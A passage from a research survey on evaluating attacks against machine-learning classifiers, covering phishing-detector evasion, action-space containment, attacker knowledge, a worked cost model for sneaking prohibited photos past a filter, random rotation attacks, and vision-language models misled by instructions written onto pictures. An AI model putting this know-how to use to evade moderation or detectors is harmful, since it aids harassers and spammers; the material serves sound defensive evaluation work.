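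That is logically correct, but an attacker with so much access may find it easier to change the model's output directly. *SpacePhish* excludes output tampering because it isn't an attack on machine learning, but that distinction wouldn't matter to a criminal. Anyone who relies on a feature-space experiment as evidence of security therefore needs to explain why the attacker can change the features but not the output.

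The cost ranking also helps predict what phishers will do. An evasive page earns nothing unless a visitor types a password, and it becomes useless once it appears on a blocklist, so a phisher has little reason to put much effort into evasion. In earlier work that Apruzzese and colleagues cite, cracking a phishing detector that ran on the user's machine took more than 24 hours of constant queries. The lowest-cost attacks in their own ranking take seconds and a few lines of code, and the attacker gets no feedback.

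They ran 12 attacks against 18 detectors that they had trained on two datasets. On one dataset, easy edits to the page cut the share of phishing pages that a logistic regression (a simple linear classifier) caught from 86% to 36%. A neural network and a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, fell from nearly 95% to about 80%. On the other dataset, the same edits had no statistically detectable effect on the random forest. Some edits made without knowledge of the detector made pages easier to catch. One random forest that used only web addresses went from catching 56% of the pages to catching about 84%. These attackers had a large action space but didn't know which actions would help them evade detection.

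### When one action space contains another

Testers often want to know whether a result for one attacker tells them anything about another. It does when one attacker can do everything the other can. Write $A(x)$ and $B(x)$ for the sets of inputs that two attackers can reach from a starting point $x$, and suppose that $A(x)$ lies inside $B(x)$ for every $x$. Let $\ell(x')$ be 1 if the model makes the error the attacker wants on input $x'$, and 0 otherwise. The worst-case error under $A$ is

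$$E_A = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{x' \in A(x)} \ell(x')\Big],$$

and $E_B$ is the same with $B$ in place of $A$. The containment rule is that $E_B \ge E_A$.

To prove it, take any starting point $x$. If some input in $A(x)$ fools the model, that input is also in $B(x)$, so both maxima are 1. If none does, the maximum over $A(x)$ is 0, and the maximum over $B(x)$ is at least 0. So the inequality holds at every starting point, and therefore on average. The proof assumes that both attackers face the same model, the same distribution of starting points and the same definition of success.

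The case for worst-case evaluation depends on this rule. A defender who can show that $E_B$ is small for some very large $B$ only has to establish that the real action space lies inside $B$, which takes less work than describing that space in full.

Pierazzi and colleagues prove, as a special case, that if a real object can fool the classifier, then so can some feature vector that satisfies the feature-space limits. A defender who could rule out all such vectors would therefore rule out all real attacks. This guarantee requires limits loose enough to include every vector a real attack could produce, side effects included. A tester who caps the number of changed features may lose the guarantee, because one piece of transplanted code can change many features.

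Reviewers can also use the rule to check published results quickly. Gilmer and colleagues use the term "hardness inversion" for a result that shows better robustness against a strictly stronger attacker than against a weaker one. For example, a defence might appear more robust to attackers with white-box access than to those with black-box access, or to attackers who accept any wrong label than to those who need a specific one. Neither can be true of the worst case, since the stronger attacker can always use the weaker one's attack.

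The check works because a search can miss damaging inputs but can't invent them. Write $\hat{E}$ for the error that a search finds. Then

$$\hat{E}_A \le E_A \le E_B,$$

so if $\hat{E}_B$ is smaller than $\hat{E}_A$, the search under $B$ has missed at least the difference. Suppose a paper reports 30% error under black-box attack and 20% under white-box attack, with the same permitted changes. The true white-box error must be at least 30%, so the reported figure is at least ten percentage points too low. Often the attack algorithm has got stuck at a point where no small step improves the attack, although a better input exists further away. Results in the expected order don't prove that an evaluation is sound, because both searches may have been weak.

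In the phishing experiments, a neural network on one dataset withstood tampering with its preprocessing better than edits to the page, although tampering requires more access. This doesn't contradict the rule that more access never weakens an attacker's best option, because the attackers applied fixed changes and didn't search for the most damaging one, and an attacker with more access can still choose a less effective change.

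### Which attackers can be ranked by knowledge

An attacker can always ignore knowledge, so the containment rule extends to attackers who have the same moves but know different amounts. The difficulty is deciding who knows more. Fenaux and Kerschbaum describe each kind of knowledge as an oracle, a source that the attacker can query for information. Oracle $O_1$ dominates oracle $O_2$ if the attacker can efficiently compute the answers of $O_2$ from those of $O_1$. Parameters dominate scores because an attacker with a model's parameters can compute its scores for any image, and scores dominate labels because an attacker with the scores can pick out the top label. An oracle can also track the number of queries left, which builds the query budget into the threat model.

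We can sort an attacker's knowledge into four categories: the model, the data, the training procedure and any added defence. Many pairs of attackers can't be ranked by how much they know. For example, one attacker may have the training data but no way to query the model, while another can query the model but has never seen the data. People call both "black-box", so a claim of black-box security could refer to either attacker.

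Fenaux and Kerschbaum also compiled success rates from recent papers on image classifiers. Against undefended models on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, an attack that used only the model's output labels succeeded 99.49% of the time. Three of the four attacks that used the model's full parameters did slightly worse, succeeding between 95.56% and 97.82% of the time. The papers measured changes to the images with different norms and attacked different models, so neither action space contained the other and the result isn't a hardness inversion. It does suggest that knowing the parameters adds little when a model is this easy to fool.

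An attacker with no access to the target model can still work on a substitute. *Your Attack Is Too DUMB* (Alecci, Conti and colleagues, 2023) examines how much the success of such attacks depends on how closely the substitute resembles the target. The attacker and defender may have different data sources, model architectures (the design of the network) and class balance (the share of training examples in each class). A match or mismatch on each gives eight cases, and an attacker usually doesn't know which one applies. The researchers collected pictures from Bing and Google for three tasks, such as telling cats from dogs, trained 72 models with different combinations of these factors, and ran about 13,000 tests.

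When the substitute model's architecture differed from the target's, most of the attacks became much less effective, and some hardly worked at all. In those cases the attacker was more likely to do better with a simple edit that needed no substitute model, such as pasting a black square on the picture. Class balance also mattered, at least in the task of telling men from women. When one class made up only 20% of the training pictures, attackers could easily pass its members off as the other class, but found the reverse extremely hard. Harmful inputs are often rare in security data too, so attackers may well find it easy to pass them off as harmless.

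Fenaux and Kerschbaum are more optimistic about how well substitutes work for attackers. They list one attack that succeeded 93.48% of the time even though the attacker didn't know the target's exact architecture. But that attacker had the target's training data and training method, and the targets had no defences. The choice of attack also matters. Alecci and colleagues tested seven optimised attacks, and the only one designed specifically to carry over between models did best in most cases.

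### Who moves first, and how often

The order of play matters because any attack procedure fixed in advance produces a particular distribution of inputs, which the defender can sample and train on. An attacker who adapts to the finished model doesn't produce a fixed distribution. Gilmer and colleagues complain that papers on detecting adversarial examples often left the order unclear. Carlini and Wagner showed that several of the detectors proposed in such papers failed against an attacker who moves second, but they didn't discuss whether the detectors might still be useful against known attacks.

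*On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2026) measures how much the order of play matters in one small game. The defender runs either an ordinary image classifier or a "defended" one, designed to withstand norm-bounded changes. The attacker can't query the defender's classifier and builds the attack on a substitute, which is also either ordinary or defended. The defender's classifier had the following error rates under one of the attacks tested on ImageNet.

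| Attacker's substitute | Target is ordinary | Target is defended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.16% | 30.01% |
| Defended | 34.84% | 36.41% |

The attacker does best by matching the defender's choice. If the defender announces the choice, the attacker will match it, so the defender should announce a defended model and accept an error rate of 36.41%. A secretive defender can do slightly better by running the ordinary model with some probability $q$, chosen so that both substitutes do equally well:

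$$58.16\,q + 30.01\,(1 - q) = 34.84\,q + 36.41\,(1 - q).$$

The solution is $q \approx 0.215$, and the error rate is then 36.07% whichever substitute the attacker uses. Secrecy lowers the error rate by 0.34 percentage points. Across nine attacks and two datasets, Fenaux and colleagues found that openness raised the error rate in 11 of 18 cases, by at most 1.04 points. These differences are small, given that defended models on ImageNet misclassified 28.34% of images with no attack. The defender could also publish $q$ without losing anything, since the attacker gains only from knowing which model is running.

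Repeated interaction matters more. A spam filter can retrain on yesterday's spam, and the spammer can see which messages got through and send more like them. An attacker can also reuse a successful input until the defender reacts, which spreads the effort of finding it over many attacks. But repeated failures give the defender evidence of an attack, and many sites respond by banning the account.

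A ban cuts off an attacker's feedback, but that matters less if attackers share what they learn. Duddu, He and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, define collusion as explicit coordination in which the outcome of one attack improves another. Someone looking for an adversarial example may send many queries and throw away every answer except the last. Someone trying to copy the model could use those discarded answers, so the two can trade them or share the cost of the queries. Attackers can also work together at different stages. One might poison the training data so that the model memorises more of it, which makes it easier for a partner to work out whose records the data contained.

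Duddu and colleagues find such combinations by checking whether one attack produces something that another needs. They report validating five previously unexplored combinations. Their precedents for collusion between attackers with different aims, such as cryptocurrency price manipulation and markets in stolen data, come from outside machine learning. A map that lists each attacker's moves separately would leave these combinations out, although showing that they are possible is not evidence that criminals use them.

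### A filter for prohibited photographs

A photo filter on a social network is a convenient case for putting these parts together. All the numbers below are invented.

The attacker wants to publish a prohibited photograph and keep it up long enough for people to see it, so only a false negative helps. A troll who wants to shock people can use any prohibited picture, and so can choose among thousands or make a new one. Someone harassing a former partner may have only a few pictures that will do. Both can make visible edits, such as cropping, recolouring, adding borders or photographing a screen, but the edits have to survive the site's resizing and compression.

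The attacker sees only whether the site published the picture, so the site acts as an oracle that returns only labels. The site bans each account after a limited number of tries, so the query budget depends on how many accounts the attacker can afford.

Suppose that each upload succeeds with probability $p = 0.1$, that the tries are independent, that an account costs $c = 2$ dollars, and that the site bans an account after $m = 3$ failures. An account gets a picture through before the ban with probability

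$$1 - (1 - p)^m = 1 - 0.9^3 = 0.271.$$

The attacker therefore needs $1/0.271$, or about 3.7 accounts on average, and the expected cost of one published picture is

$$\frac{c}{1 - (1 - p)^m} \approx 7.40 \text{ dollars}.$$

| Success chance per upload | Failures before a ban | Expected accounts | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3 | 3.7 | 7.40 dollars |
| 0.05 | 3 | 7.0 | 14 dollars |
| 0.1 | 1 | 10 | 20 dollars |
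| 0.05 | 1 | 20 | 40 dollars |

Making the filter twice as hard to fool raises the cost to about 14 dollars. Banning accounts after one failure instead raises it to 20 dollars. The site could also reach 20 dollars while still allowing three failures if it made each account cost about 5.40 dollars, perhaps by requiring a phone number. Someone who studied only the filter would miss the last two options.

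The one-failure rule can also ban innocent users. Suppose the filter wrongly rejects one innocent photograph in a hundred, again independently. A user who uploads 100 holiday pictures then has a 63% chance of losing the account under the one-failure rule and about an 8% chance under the three-failure rule. Few sites would accept a 63% chance, so the ban rule may be less useful to the defender than it appears from the table.

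Whether a cost of 7.40 dollars deters an attacker depends on what the attacker gains. A spammer who makes 10 dollars from each published picture will continue if each one costs 7.40 dollars and stop if it costs 14, while a harasser may pay much more than 14 dollars. The cost per picture falls if the first success reveals an edit that works on every other picture until the site retrains its filter. A spammer who posts 20 pictures this way pays about 37 cents for each, and sharing the edit with other attackers lowers the cost per picture further.

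The value of $p$ is the weakest part of the calculation. Real tries aren't independent, because a picture that the filter has rejected is likely to fail again after a small edit. A more basic problem is that $p$ depends on which changes the site tested. Suppose the site estimated 0.1 by testing only faint, norm-bounded changes, but attackers who crop and add borders succeed 30% of the time. They would then need about 1.5 accounts, costing roughly 3 dollars, and the site would have overestimated its protection by more than a factor of two. A worst-case test would have avoided this mistake only if someone had thought to include crops and borders in it.

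Finally, the attacker may not need to fool the filter. A harasser could send the pictures to the victim's friends in private messages, post a link to another website or use a platform with no filter. A spammer could buy an old account whose uploads the site no longer checks. If such an account costs 10 dollars, the spammer won't spend more than that to fool the filter, so raising the cost of fooling it from 14 dollars to 40 won't keep any more of the spammer's pictures off the site.

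## Experiments with random and simple transformations

In a test-set attack, the attacker submits ordinary, unmodified inputs until the model gets one wrong. This works against any model with nonzero test error, and Gilmer and colleagues found that every defence they surveyed had some test error.

If a model's test error is $e$ and the attacker submits a fresh ordinary input each time, the attacker needs $1/e$ tries on average to find one the model gets wrong. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) report accuracies for two classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. A standard network got 92.62% of the unmodified test images right, and a network trained to withstand norm-bounded changes got 80.21%. An attacker would therefore need about 14 tries on average against the standard network and about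 5 against the defended one. Gilmer and colleagues cite eleven papers whose defences also raise test error.

Every norm limit allows $\delta = 0$, which leaves the input unmodified. The norm-bounded error therefore includes every mistake on unmodified inputs. A defence can lower this total while making more of those mistakes, which take no skill to exploit. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on who is attacking.

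Goodfellow dissented from his co-authors on this point. He thinks the share of inputs a model gets wrong matters less than whether an attacker can find the errors easily, repeat them and reuse them against other models. To choose between two models, he would estimate how often an attacker will be present. Suppose a defence adds $c$ to the error on ordinary inputs and takes $g$ off the error on attacked ones. If both kinds of error cost the same and a share $q$ of inputs comes from attackers, the defence is worth having when

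$$q > \frac{c}{c + g}.$$

For one defence that Goodfellow had helped develop, attackers using a specified norm-bounded attack would have to be present at least 7.1% of the time.

People without any expertise also find errors. Gilmer and colleagues searched Twitter for pictures that had fooled Not Hotdog, a phone app that decides whether a photograph contains a hot dog. They found pictures of a granola bar, a traffic cone and a dachshund in a hot dog costume. They count the first two, which are ordinary photographs, as test-set attacks. People presumably post their successes more often than their failures, so the pictures don't show how often attempts succeed.

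A very low test error would stop the test-set attack, but not necessarily a stronger one. On an artificial dataset with many dimensions, an attacker who searched for errors found them reliably even when the model's test error was below $10^{-8}$. A test-set attacker would have needed more than 100 million tries on average.

### A line across a digit

The next simplest attacker repeats one crude change with random variations. Gilmer and colleagues tried this on what was then the best defence for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Its designers had trained the classifier to withstand changes of up to 0.3 in each pixel (on a scale from 0 to 1), and nobody had broken it within that limit despite many attempts. The attack drew a line across the digit at a random angle and, if the classifier still gave the right answer, tried another. It used no information about the model's weights, design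 or training data, and needed a median of 6 queries to find an error.

If every line had the same chance of success, a median of 6 would mean a chance of 11% to 13% per line. But the median doesn't show how many lines the harder half of the digits needed, which might have been many more. A badly placed line can also make a digit ambiguous to a person, in which case the classifier's error matters little. The experiment is a quick demonstration that the defence failed against a plausible attack outside its norm limit, and doesn't measure how often that would happen in practice.

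### Four attackers with the same moves

Engstrom and colleagues measured how much depends on the attacker's method. They gave four attackers the same action space. Each could rotate an image by up to 30 degrees and shift it by up to about 10% of its size in each direction, which is at most 3 pixels for CIFAR-10 images, which are 32 pixels wide. Black pixels filled the gaps at the edges. Three numbers (the angle and the two shifts) describe any move in this space.

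The random attacker applies one random combination. The worst-of-10 attacker tries ten and keeps the one on which the model performs worst. The gradient attacker starts from a random combination and takes 200 small steps, each in the direction that increases the model's loss fastest, which requires full knowledge of the model. The grid attacker tries all 775 combinations of 5 horizontal shifts, 5 vertical shifts and 31 angles. Engstrom and colleagues ran these attacks on standard networks for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and measured the following accuracies.

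| Attacker | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untouched images) | 99.31% | 92.62% | 75.96% |
| One random transformation | 94.23% | 60.93% | 63.39% |
| Worst of 10 random | 73.32% | 20.13% | 47.83% |
| Gradient, 200 steps | 79.84% | 62.69% | 63.12% |
| Grid of 775 | 26.02% | 2.80% | 31.42% |

These networks are from 2017, so results on them are weak evidence about current ones, but the comparison between attackers is still useful. On CIFAR-10, the gradient attacker, who knew everything about the model, did slightly worse than an attacker who made a single random try. With ten random tries, an attacker who knew nothing about the model fooled it on four images out of five.

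By the containment rule, the true error for the gradient attacker is at least as high as the grid's 97.20%. The gradient search found only 37.31%, so it missed at least 59 percentage points. A tester who used only the gradient attack, the standard tool for norm-bounded changes, would have thought the network far safer than it was.

To test whether the transformations fooled the networks only by pushing part of the object out of the frame, Engstrom and colleagues put each image on a larger black canvas, so that nothing was lost, and retrained the networks on these padded images. The grid still reduced accuracy to 6.55% on CIFAR-10 and 15.38% on ImageNet. Rotations had more effect than shifts on CIFAR-10, where a grid of angles alone reduced accuracy to 24.71% and a grid of shifts alone reduced it to 66.17%.

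### Why the gradient attacker got stuck

An attacker who follows the gradient to increase the loss stops at the first peak. Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss for a few images as a function of angle and shift, and found many peaks where the loss was still too low to make the model give the wrong label. MNIST had fewer peaks, but it had large flat areas where the gradient gave the attacker no useful direction.

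Suppose a photograph fools the model only at angles between −21 and −18 degrees and between 24 and 27 degrees. An attacker who starts at 5 degrees may climb to a small peak at 8 degrees and stay there, where the model is not fooled. Ten angles drawn at random from the whole range of −30 to 30 degrees have about a 65% chance of including at least one that works. The real fooling angles were similarly scattered, with gaps between them.

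With norm-bounded changes, by contrast, the attacker can alter thousands of pixels independently, and earlier experiments had found that gradient searches from different starting points usually reach similarly high losses. Engstrom and colleagues suggest that having only three numbers to adjust makes it much harder for a search to avoid getting stuck at a low peak in the loss. Having so few numbers also makes an exhaustive search feasible. Anyone who repeats the 775-point grid on the same model and images should get the same result, whereas a norm-bounded score depends on the quality of the search.

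The grid can still miss angles and shifts that fall between its points, so 2.80% is an upper limit on the worst-case accuracy.

Engstrom and colleagues added random rotations and shifts to the training images, which raised accuracy against the grid attack from 2.80% to 58.90% on CIFAR-10, but only from 31.42% to 32.90% on ImageNet. The ImageNet network's accuracy on untouched images fell from 75.96% to 65.96%. In Goodfellow's formula, the ImageNet loss $c$ is therefore 10 points and the gain $g$ is about 1.5, so this training would improve overall accuracy only if more than about 87% of inputs came from grid attackers.

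Another way of training in the same action space avoided that drawback. It applied ten random transformations to each training image and trained the network on the one it handled worst. The network reached an ImageNet accuracy of 52.76% against the grid and 76.14% on untouched images. Worst-case training was better here than training on random examples, but someone had to include rotations and shifts in the action space first. Training against norm-bounded changes didn't make the networks reliably better at resisting rotations and shifts.

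### The arithmetic of repeated tries

One random transformation left the CIFAR-10 network right 60.93% of the time. If every image were equally vulnerable and the tries were independent, ten of them would leave

$$0.6093^{10} \approx 0.007,$$

or 0.7% of images correctly classified. Engstrom and colleagues measured 20.13%. They did not do the calculation that follows, which uses their figures to work out what the difference implies about the images.

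Let $s$ be the chance that a particular image survives one random transformation, meaning that the model still classifies it correctly. The image survives $k$ independent tries with probability $s^k$, so the accuracy against a worst-of-$k$ attack is the average of $s^k$ over all images. If $s$ were 60.93% for every image, the accuracy after ten tries would be 0.7%. If instead 60.93% of the images always survived and the rest never did, the accuracy would stay at 60.93%. The measured accuracy is 20.13%, between these two values, so some images must be more vulnerable than others.

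A Beta distribution is a standard way to describe how a probability varies from one item to another. It has two parameters, $a$ and $b$, and gives

$$\mathbb{E}[s^k] = \prod_{i=0}^{k-1} \frac{a + i}{a + b + i}.$$

With $a = 0.96$ and $b = 0.616$, the formula gives 60.9% for one try and 20.1% for ten. A formula with two parameters can usually fit two measurements, so this agreement isn't evidence for it. A prediction for 775 tries is a better test, and the same procedure works for the other two datasets.

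| Dataset | Ten tries, if images were equally vulnerable | Ten tries, measured | 775 tries, Beta prediction | Grid of 775, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 55.2% | 73.32% | 30% | 26.02% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.7% | 20.13% | 1.4% | 2.80% |
| ImageNet | 1.0% | 47.83% | 29% | 31.42% |

The predictions are fairly close for MNIST and ImageNet. For CIFAR-10 the prediction is half the measured figure, though both are small. The grid points aren't random draws, so an exact match would be a coincidence. Of the grid's 25 combinations of shifts, 16 include a shift of the maximum allowed size, whereas random draws seldom land at the limit. Some images may also have no fooling transformation, which this Beta distribution doesn't account for.

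The figures also include the 7.38% of CIFAR-10 images that the network misclassified before any transformation. If those images always failed, 65.8% of the others would survive one try and 21.7% would survive ten, compared with the 1.5% expected after ten if they were all equally vulnerable. The images would therefore still have to differ a lot in vulnerability. Engstrom and colleagues' count of the grid points that fooled the network supports this. Most images were vulnerable to only a few of the transformations, but a significant fraction were vulnerable to at least 20% of them.

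For large $k$, the CIFAR-10 formula is close to

$$0.87\,k^{-0.616}.$$

This is a power law, which falls much more slowly than the exponential $0.6093^k$. Each doubling of the number of tries removes about 35% of the surviving images. On ImageNet, the exponent is about 0.11, and each doubling removes only about 7.5%. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) prove that, in general, each item's chance of surviving every try falls exponentially, but the average follows a power law when enough items have a success rate very close to zero. Attacks succeed on the easy items early, and the hard ones that remain dominate the average.

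With language models, too, an attacker who randomly varies a request is more likely to succeed with more tries. Earlier work reported that this relationship follows a power law, but Biroli (2026) argues against that in *Escaping Alignment*.

The Beta distribution also gives the chance that the next try will work after $n$ failures. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) derives the formula for problems that a language model has failed to solve, and with the CIFAR-10 parameters it becomes

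$$\frac{0.616}{1.576 + n}.$$

The first try on a random image has a 39% chance of success. The chance on the same image falls to 24% after one failure, 5% after ten, and 0.6% after a hundred, because each failure is evidence that the image is one of the hard ones.

An attacker who can choose the starting point should switch to a new picture after every failure, and will need 2.6 tries on average. An attacker who needs one particular picture may also succeed quickly, since two tries are enough for more than half of the images. But if the picture is resistant, further tries help little, and the site may ban the account before one works. In the photo-filter example, the troll with thousands of pictures is better off than the harasser with only a few, even if both use the same edits. A test that reports only an average success rate per try would not show this difference.

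### Where random search does badly

These results depend on the attacker having a small set of possible moves, an appreciable share of which work. Random noise on individual pixels is much less effective than optimised noise. In experiments by Szegedy and colleagues, random noise about 16 times larger than the optimised changes still left half of the digits correctly classified. Gilmer and colleagues acknowledge this evidence and add that training on random noise also has less effect than training on optimised noise.

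A simplified classifier shows why the best attack changes the score so much more than random changes do. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of $n$ pixel values, all weights have the same size $w$, and the attacker may raise or lower each pixel by $\varepsilon$. The best attack moves every pixel in the direction that pushes the score toward an error, which changes the score by $n w \varepsilon$. If the attacker picks the directions at random, most of the changes cancel out, and the typical total is only $\sqrt{n}\,w\varepsilon$.

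A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with 3 colour values each, so $n = 3072$, and the optimised attack on a weighted sum is about $\sqrt{n} \approx 55$ times stronger than a typical random one. Trying more random patterns hardly helps, because the chance that one reaches even a tenth of the best attack's effect is less than one in 50 million. The same cancellation probably explains much of the difference between random and optimised attacks on real networks, although these aren't weighted sums.

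A tester needs to know which changes an attacker can make before choosing a search method. For rotations and shifts, ten random tries worked better than 200 gradient steps, but a tester who relied on random tries for norm-bounded noise would badly underestimate the danger. If the attacker can combine rotation with cropping, colour changes, borders and overlaid shapes, there are more parameters to choose, and a grid soon becomes too large to search. Whether random tries still work then depends on how common the damaging combinations are.

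Gilmer and colleagues propose testing a defence on families of transformations that its designers left out of training. They consider this more reliable than trying to measure the worst case in the norm-bounded game, though still limited. They also say that resisting a simple transformation attacker is necessary for resisting a sophisticated one with the same moves, which follows from the containment rule. It isn't sufficient, so a model that passes a random test may still fail against an attacker who searches for a transformation that works.

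### How current models handle simple changes

Recent studies mostly test vision-language models, which take a picture and a question and reply in words. Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025), in *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, come closest to repeating the comparison between one try and many. They made 27 altered versions of each picture and checked whether the model's answer changed. The figures below cover 560 pictures and two commercial models, both since superseded.

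| Change to the picture | Versions | GPT-4o: average version | GPT-4o: at least one version | Gemini 2.0 Flash: average version | Gemini 2.0 Flash: at least one version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sideways shift of 4 to 16 pixels | 8 | 8% | 19% | 7% | 17% |
| Padding or cropping | 8 | 8% | 18% | 7% | 17% |
| Rotation by 30 degrees either way | 2 | 8% | 15% | 8% | 16% |
| Shrinking to 90% | 1 | 8% | 8% | 6% | 6% |
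| Short text written on the picture | 6 | 34% | 92% | 12% | 41% |

If the eight shifts affected GPT-4o's answers independently, at least one would change the answer for about 49% of the pictures. The measured figure was 19%, which again suggests that some pictures are much more vulnerable than others, although the similarity between neighbouring shifts may also contribute. Together, the two rotations changed almost as many answers as they would have if independent (15%). An attacker with a few tries might therefore do better with different kinds of change than with several versions of the same kind.

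These percentages aren't attack success rates, because a changed answer may be a correction, and many of the questions, such as whether a squirrel is climbing upwards, might properly get a different answer after a rotation. The shifts also wrapped pixels from one side of the picture to the other, which doesn't happen when someone moves a camera. Writing text on a picture was easily the most effective change against both models, but some of the texts told the model what to answer, so that result partly reflects how the models follow instructions in a picture, as well as their vision.

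An attacker who can't query the target might use another model to find vulnerable pictures. Rosenfeld and colleagues found that pictures that were unstable for one open model tended to be unstable for others, but the correlations were only between 0.11 and 0.35.

*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) measured accuracy instead of changed answers. It tested 11 models that anyone can download, under 133 combinations of distortion and strength. The main results cover nine of the models, which got between 85% and 91% right with clean pictures on a benchmark of mostly visual questions. Most mild distortions lowered a model's accuracy by no more than one percentage point. The most damaging setting for each model lowered it by between 26 and 34 points. The most harmful distortions were resampling the picture (changing its resolution) and stretching it elastically.

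How bad a picture looked poorly predicted how much the models' performance dropped. Severe darkening lowered scores by 1.6 points on average, while a mild blur like that of patterned glass lowered them by 8.1. Turning the picture upside down lowered scores more than 39 of the 42 distortions at their highest strength. Larger models weren't consistently more robust.

An attacker could choose the distortion on such a list that does the most damage on average, without querying the target. Choosing the best distortion separately for each picture would do at least as well, but the 34-point figure doesn't measure that. Some of the strongest distortions may make a picture hard for a person to read, and a pirate or harasser would have no use for those.

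Other results are more reassuring. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) reports that vision-language models are fairly robust to many common distortions, presumably because these are common in their training data. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) tested versions of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. Cropping did not reduce accuracy and often improved it, while mirroring and shifting reduced it only slightly. However, these results are averages over single changes, and the CIFAR-10 figures show that ten tries can do much more damage than one.

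Designers can also build resistance to a particular transformation into a network. *Alias-Free ViT* (2025) describes an image classifier designed to give the same answer when a picture moves by a whole or fractional number of pixels. Under the worst shift of up to six pixels, it was consistently more accurate on ImageNet than the standard designs its developers compared it with. This protection may not extend to other transformations. The modified networks in *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (2026) were more resistant to shifts but not to rotation or scaling, and some were less stable under rotation than the unmodified networks.

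The content of the picture also matters. In *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (2026), vision-language models handled rotation well in photographs and worst in symbolic sketches. When matching characters across different sizes, they were nearly perfect with Times New Roman and English handwriting but substantially worse with Omniglot, a collection of characters from many alphabets. The models seem to rely on recognising what is in the picture rather than working out how it has been transformed. If so, an attacker who can choose the starting image would do better with an unfamiliar symbol than with a photograph of a familiar object.

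## Experiments on defences outside the attacks they were built for

Several experiments have trained a model to resist one set of changes and then attacked it with another, to test whether the resistance carries over. If it usually did, designers would have little need to know the attacker's action space in advance, because a defence against some convenient set of changes would also work against many of the others.

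### A digit classifier outside its norm limit

Gilmer and colleagues ran a stronger test on the MNIST defence that had failed against random lines, again allowing changes beyond its limit of 0.3 per pixel. The test imitated an attacker who must keep the content of a picture. The attacker could change everything except the digit and its immediate surroundings, defined as every pixel brighter than 0.7 and every pixel within two steps of such a pixel, counting steps horizontally and vertically. The classifier got none of the altered digits right.

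The designers couldn't have fixed this by raising their limit. The altered pictures are so far from the originals, in any of the usual norms, that a limit high enough to include them would also include pictures of other digits, for which the original label would be wrong. Gilmer and colleagues expected the defence to fail, since its designers had never claimed that it worked beyond a limit of 0.3. Gilmer's team doesn't report how an undefended classifier did against the same attack, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the defence made things worse or just didn't help.

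Engstrom and colleagues compared the accuracy of standard networks with that of networks trained against norm-bounded changes, testing both on rotated and shifted inputs.

| Attack | MNIST, standard | MNIST, norm-trained | CIFAR-10, standard | CIFAR-10, norm-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.31% | 98.65% | 92.62% | 80.21% |
| One random transformation | 94.23% | 88.02% | 60.93% | 58.33% |
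| Worst of 10 random | 73.32% | 51.18% | 20.13% | 19.38% |
| Grid, shifts only | 89.80% | 34.13% | 66.17% | 59.02% |
| Grid, rotations only | 70.98% | 72.03% | 24.71% | 20.98% |
| Grid, both | 26.02% | 1.20% | 2.80% | 6.02% |

On digits, norm training cut accuracy against the full grid from 26.02% to 1.20%. The loss came mainly from shifts, since the two networks handled rotations alone about equally well. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, the norm-trained network did slightly better than the standard one against the full grid and slightly worse against everything else. It also classified fewer of the untouched photographs correctly. Of the photographs each network got right when untouched, the norm-trained network still got 7.5% right against the full grid, and the standard one 3.0%.

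The harm on digits may depend on the network. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, ran similar tests with a different digit network. Their undefended version scored 0.0% against rotations and shifts, so norm training couldn't have made it worse. On photographs, their norm-trained network again scored slightly higher than the undefended one, at about 9% compared with 5.9%. Norm training seems to give little protection against rotations and shifts, and sometimes makes a network more vulnerable to them.

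Tramèr and Boneh also examined the norm-trained digit network and found that its first layer had learned to ignore any pixel value below a threshold. Most pixels in these pictures are black, and a change of at most 0.3 can't lift a black pixel over the threshold, so the noise never reaches the rest of the network. This works well against the attack the designers had in mind, but a change of more than 0.3 to a single pixel gets through, which probably explains why the background attack succeeded so easily.

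### When one kind of protection costs another

Tramèr and Boneh asked whether a model could resist several kinds of change to its input at once. They first proved, for an artificial problem, that it sometimes can't. In this problem, the label $y$ is either $+1$ or $-1$. The input contains one strong clue, $x_0$, which equals $y$ most of the time, and $d$ weak clues, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean $y\eta$ and standard deviation 1, where $\eta$ is small.

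Suppose, for illustration, that the label is $+1$, there are 10,000 weak clues and $\eta = 0.02$. The weak clues then add up to 200 on average, with a standard deviation of 100, so their sum has the right sign about 98% of the time. An attacker who can change every number by up to 0.04 can move that average from 200 to $-200$, but hardly affects the strong clue. An attacker who can change the numbers by a total of at most 2, divided among them in any way, can flip the strong clue from 1 to $-1$, but can lower the weak clues' average sum only from 200 to 198.

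A model that trusts the strong clue therefore resists the $\ell_\infty$ attacker and falls to the $\ell_1$ attacker, and a model that trusts the weak clues does the reverse. Tramèr and Boneh prove that no cleverer model escapes. If $E_\infty$ and $E_1$ are the error rates under the two attacks (with limits $2\eta$ and 2), then for every classifier

$$\frac{E_\infty + E_1}{2} \ge \frac{1}{2},$$

which is no better than giving the same answer every time. They prove nearly the same result for $\ell_\infty$ changes combined with rotations and shifts, which can hide the strong clue among the weak ones.

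Real pictures are much more complicated, and Tramèr and Boneh don't claim that the proof carries over to them. So they also trained networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, using whichever attack was currently most effective on each image. The table gives accuracy when the attacker can choose either $\ell_\infty$ noise or a rotation with a shift for each image.

| Network trained against | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
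|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Noise only | 0.2% | 8.7% |
| Rotations and shifts only | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Both | 83.8% | 65.7% |

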